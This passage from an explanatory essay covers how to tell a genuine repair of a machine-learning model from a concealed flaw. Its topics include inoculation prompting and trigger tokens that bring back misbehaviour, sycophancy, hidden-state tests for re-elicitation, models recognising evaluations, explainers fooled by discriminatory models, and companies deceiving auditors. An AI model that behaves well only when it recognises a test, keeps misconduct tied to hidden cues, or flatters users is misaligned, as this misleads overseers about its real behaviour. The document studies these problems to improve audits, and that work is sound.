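Africa and Holmes tested this by putting the deleted token back into a finished model. The bad behaviour returned, and the model strongly preferred reckless answers to safe ones. Training had tied the behaviour to the token, so deleting the token had only removed the trigger and left the behaviour in the model.

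When a model is fine-tuned on fixed examples, explaining the bad ones away usually ties the behaviour to a cue rather than removing it. This still does more than conceal the flaw. In the parcel company's case, the mock applications improved the audit without helping any real applicant, whereas people who talk to an inoculated model without using a cue do get better answers. The protection depends on how often the cues turn up by accident and how easily someone can find them on purpose. Clean examples under varied prompts narrow the range of cues, and if the main cue is a token users cannot type, it is much harder to trigger.

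The evidence for reinforcement learning is less complete. Anthropic measured its reduction of 75% to 90% without the training prompt, so the result does not show how much misconduct the prompt would bring back. Dubiński and colleagues' results with models' own outputs suggest that the prompt might bring back less than it does after ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test full reinforcement learning.

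Some methods do try to delete the behaviour. Africa and Holmes compared theirs with one called GRAFT, which sends the changes caused by flagged bad examples into a separate set of weights and then deletes them. GRAFT left less bad behaviour in 11 of 12 comparisons on their main tasks, but it could also delete behaviour the developer wanted. On the sports task, the researchers wanted the model to learn to add historical background to its advice. One model did this in 13% of its answers after GRAFT and 89% after training with the new token.

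The new token did not help with sycophancy. With it, one model agreed with users' wrong answers to maths problems 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% after stratified inoculation. These tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so blocking access to a cue could not have solved the problem. Preventing agreement may not be enough, because the model also has to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on problems designed to rule out shortcuts.

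## How can a repair be told from a concealment?

Every test of a data fix needs information about the true target that the fix did not use. This information can come from a new measurement, a stated assumption, a later event such as a missed loan payment, or a situation unlike those in training. Maths problems that rule out shortcuts, for example, provide such information, so they can expose a flaw that ordinary problems miss.

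### Measuring the true target in a small sample

An auditor can measure the true target for some people and compare it with the model's scores, as researchers did when they checked hospital software's scores against patients' health. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises auditors to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict before they work with the data.

The sample can be fairly small because the model has already scored everyone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine the two. To estimate a true average, the auditor calculates

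average score of everyone − average of (score − true value) in the sample.

Suppose the parcel company's model gives 5,000 night workers an average score of 3.0. Outside assessors watch a random 100 of them and rate them an average of 0.5 points higher than the model does. The corrected average is 3.5. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the model's error is about 0.3 to 0.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so the model does underrate night workers.

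The company then applies a fix, and the average difference falls to 0.05. The interval now runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so half of the original penalty could remain. Watching 400 workers would halve the interval's width.

The auditor's choice of whom to sample also matters. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines labels that AI systems assign to texts. In its example, the cases the AI missed caused all of the bias, so removing the false alarms did not help. But false alarms are much easier to check. If a model flags 500 of 10,000 applicants and misses 190 others, a random 100 of the unflagged applicants will include only about two of the misses. The people who check the sample should also not know the outcome under study, since it could influence their judgement.

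If nobody can measure the true target, several imperfect measures may help. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines them on the assumption that their errors are unrelated once the true value is known. Medical spending and recorded diagnoses would probably violate that assumption, because poor access to doctors lowers both. A small sample of accurate labels can test the assumption, but it can easily miss a violation.

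Fairness research often lacks an independent measure. *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that researchers have typically tested resampling, which balances the training data much as Amsterdam's reweighting did, on convenience samples that have their own biases. The paper instead uses audit studies, in which researchers know that two fictitious applicants are equally qualified because they wrote both applications. But changing an applicant's name does not reveal every bias, as the admissions experiment showed.

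### How much hidden bias would change the answer?

Nobody can measure crimes that the police never discover, but an auditor can calculate how many such crimes it would take to overturn a finding. This calculation is a form of sensitivity analysis.

Suppose 600 defendants are not re-arrested, and a model had rated 150 of them as high risk. Its false positive rate appears to be 25%. Now suppose 50 of the 600 did reoffend without being caught. If the model rated all 50 as high risk, the true rate is 100/550, or 18%. If it rated none of them as high risk, the true rate is 150/550, or 27%. If another group's rate is 22%, an auditor cannot tell which group the model treats worse.

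*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. Black and white defendants with the same score had similar re-arrest rates. A standard statistical test would find a difference between the two groups if an additional 20 white defendants, all with the same score, had reoffended without being arrested. The number rose to 30 when the researchers limited how many of them could share a score.

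Crimes that don't lead to arrest could also create a false appearance of bias. In data from Pennsylvania, a score the researchers built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but this could be an illusion if just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

The range of possible AUCs widens quickly as the share of hidden reoffenders grows. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If 5% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing, to 0.84.

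Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated such calculations for many kinds of bias and tried them on 14 datasets common in fairness research. In one test on income data, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. With those errors, the gap between groups in a supposedly fair model could reach its largest possible value.

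These are worst cases, and an auditor can narrow them by assuming more about who escapes arrest. But a wrong assumption gives false confidence, so Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with very few assumptions and adding more later. Sensitivity analysis can show that the evidence for a repair would no longer hold if the labels were slightly biased, but it cannot show whether a fix is a repair.

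### Waiting to see who repays

A lender eventually learns how profitable each loan was. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) used these profits to test a large US online lending platform that approves and prices loans automatically. If the platform judges risk correctly, and competition pushes it to earn the same expected return from every borrower, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans are unusually profitable, the platform has probably overcharged that group.

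Comparing default rates would be less reliable. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone with a risk below 10%. If most accepted borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

The researchers studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and sex from information such as their names. For each group, the researchers calculated the annual return r at which

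amount lent = Σ paymentₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where t is the time in years until each payment. A lender that hands over $1,000 and gets back $1,080 a year later earns 8%. The table also gives the changes they predicted if the platform's risk model received race and sex.

| Borrowers | Annual return | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
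| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Little change |

Black borrowers and men had therefore received relatively favourable terms. The platform seeks higher returns from riskier borrowers, but this could not explain the result, because its target returns for both groups were among the highest. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not seem to explain it either.

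The likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The platform kept its scores secret, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or sex. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The platform's prices fitted this pattern, because at the same interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and sex to the model corrected its estimates, but US law forbids lenders to use them this way.

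This test depends on accepting profit as the yardstick. Someone whose true target is wider access to credit might not consider the corrected model a repair. Profit also depends partly on the lender's own decisions. Fawkes and colleagues note that the interest rate affects whether people can repay. If overcharging causes some borrowers to default, their loans earn less, and the test could make the overcharging look like generosity.

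The test also compares only averages among people who got loans. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly. It could also miss the problem of thin credit files, because overcharging reliable borrowers and undercharging unreliable ones in the same group can leave the average return unchanged.

### Looking inside the model

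Other tests examine how a model reaches its answers. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a model's calculations for a step that stands in for a protected characteristic. The step must meet two conditions:

- Its result, X, is strongly associated with the characteristic, Z.
- Replacing its result with another random person's result often changes the model's answer.

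They measure the association as

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

In one experiment, the researchers removed sex from census data and trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of questions, to predict income. The test showed that the first question used a field whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". An automatic correction then replaced a later question, about education, with a fixed answer. The first question remained but had much less influence.

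This kind of test needs access to the model's code, data on the protected characteristic and an honest developer. It can miss many weak proxies that act together, like the 25 clues in the parcel company's form. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends the approach to linear regression and allows exceptions for inputs that a business can justify, though somebody still has to decide which exceptions are reasonable. Finding a proxy for sex does not show whether the model's label is biased.

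Auditors often use LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's answer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race on real data while both tools gave harmless-looking explanations. A developer could therefore present a clean explanation of a model whose behaviour had not improved.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still lists such manipulation among the most significant findings in its field. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection methods exist but cannot eliminate the manipulation in general.

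These tools can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. If the auditor has a specific question, running the model repeatedly can work better. For example, the auditor can change a postcode to see whether the score changes.

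### Testing a language model away from its training

Developers usually want a language model to behave well in general, which no single measurement captures. They therefore test it in situations unlike its training data, which requires knowing what that data contained. Anthropic did this in its audits and found that training on test-like scenarios had brought little wider improvement.

A clean result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. If a model misbehaves on none of 300 randomly chosen prompts, a developer can be 95% confident that it would misbehave on fewer than about 1% of prompts from the same source. This estimate does not extend to prompts with cues from the training data.

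A developer can check for conditional misalignment by restoring those cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* describes such a test on versions of a small Qwen model, each trained on one of five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. On average, 1.2% of their answers were misaligned without any instruction, compared with 48.1% when the training instruction was restored.

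Finding the cues that nobody has thought of is harder. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside it just before it starts to answer. They measured how closely the state under each test prompt matched the average state during training. They compared this with a simpler method, which measured how closely the test prompt's wording matched the training instruction. The table shows how well each method ranked prompts by how strongly they brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

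| Behaviour and model size | Similar internal state | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A developer could use this method to sort a long list of prompts and test the most suspicious first. The method requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of the training context, so it is less useful when nobody knows which examples caused the problem. The researchers studied only two behaviours in one family of models and do not claim that the similar states cause the behaviour to return.

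### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a fix look better than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. If extra training raises that share to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1.45%, although the model behaves no better with real users.

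Models recognise tests fairly well when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 records of conversations and agent tasks into tests (413) and real use (333). The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported AUCs of up to 0.83 on a different collection, and up to 0.95 for agent tasks.

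These figures depend on how researchers collect the records. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies in real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in judgements. Their test also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it recognized a test unprompted, but this misses cases where the model doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined internal states instead and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied.

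Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed statements about being tested from models' reasoning and found small effects at most. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a clean result, but it does not show that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

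The doubt can be enough to stop an assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue one because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also describes a partial remedy in which Hua and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal states of a specially trained model so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users.

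Developers can also build tests from real conversations by replacing the last few messages with new ones. Li and colleagues found that after they replaced nine messages, traces of the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked like a test.

### Keeping the evidence separate from the fix

A good test stops being independent once developers use it to choose a fix. Suppose the parcel company tries 20 useless fixes, and each has a 5% chance of passing the assessors' test by luck. If the results are independent of one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one fix will pass.

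In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about audits that rely on a company's answers to an auditor's questions. If the company knows everything the auditor knows about what the right answers should look like, it can always give answers that seem both fair and honest. Public test data therefore cannot rule out deception. They recommend that auditors collect their own labelled cases and keep them private.

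The parcel company could train its model on half of the outside assessors' scores and keep the other half for a single final check. That would guard against lucky results but not against errors that both halves share. To catch those, the company would need evidence from another source, such as a count of the parcels each shift sends to the wrong address.
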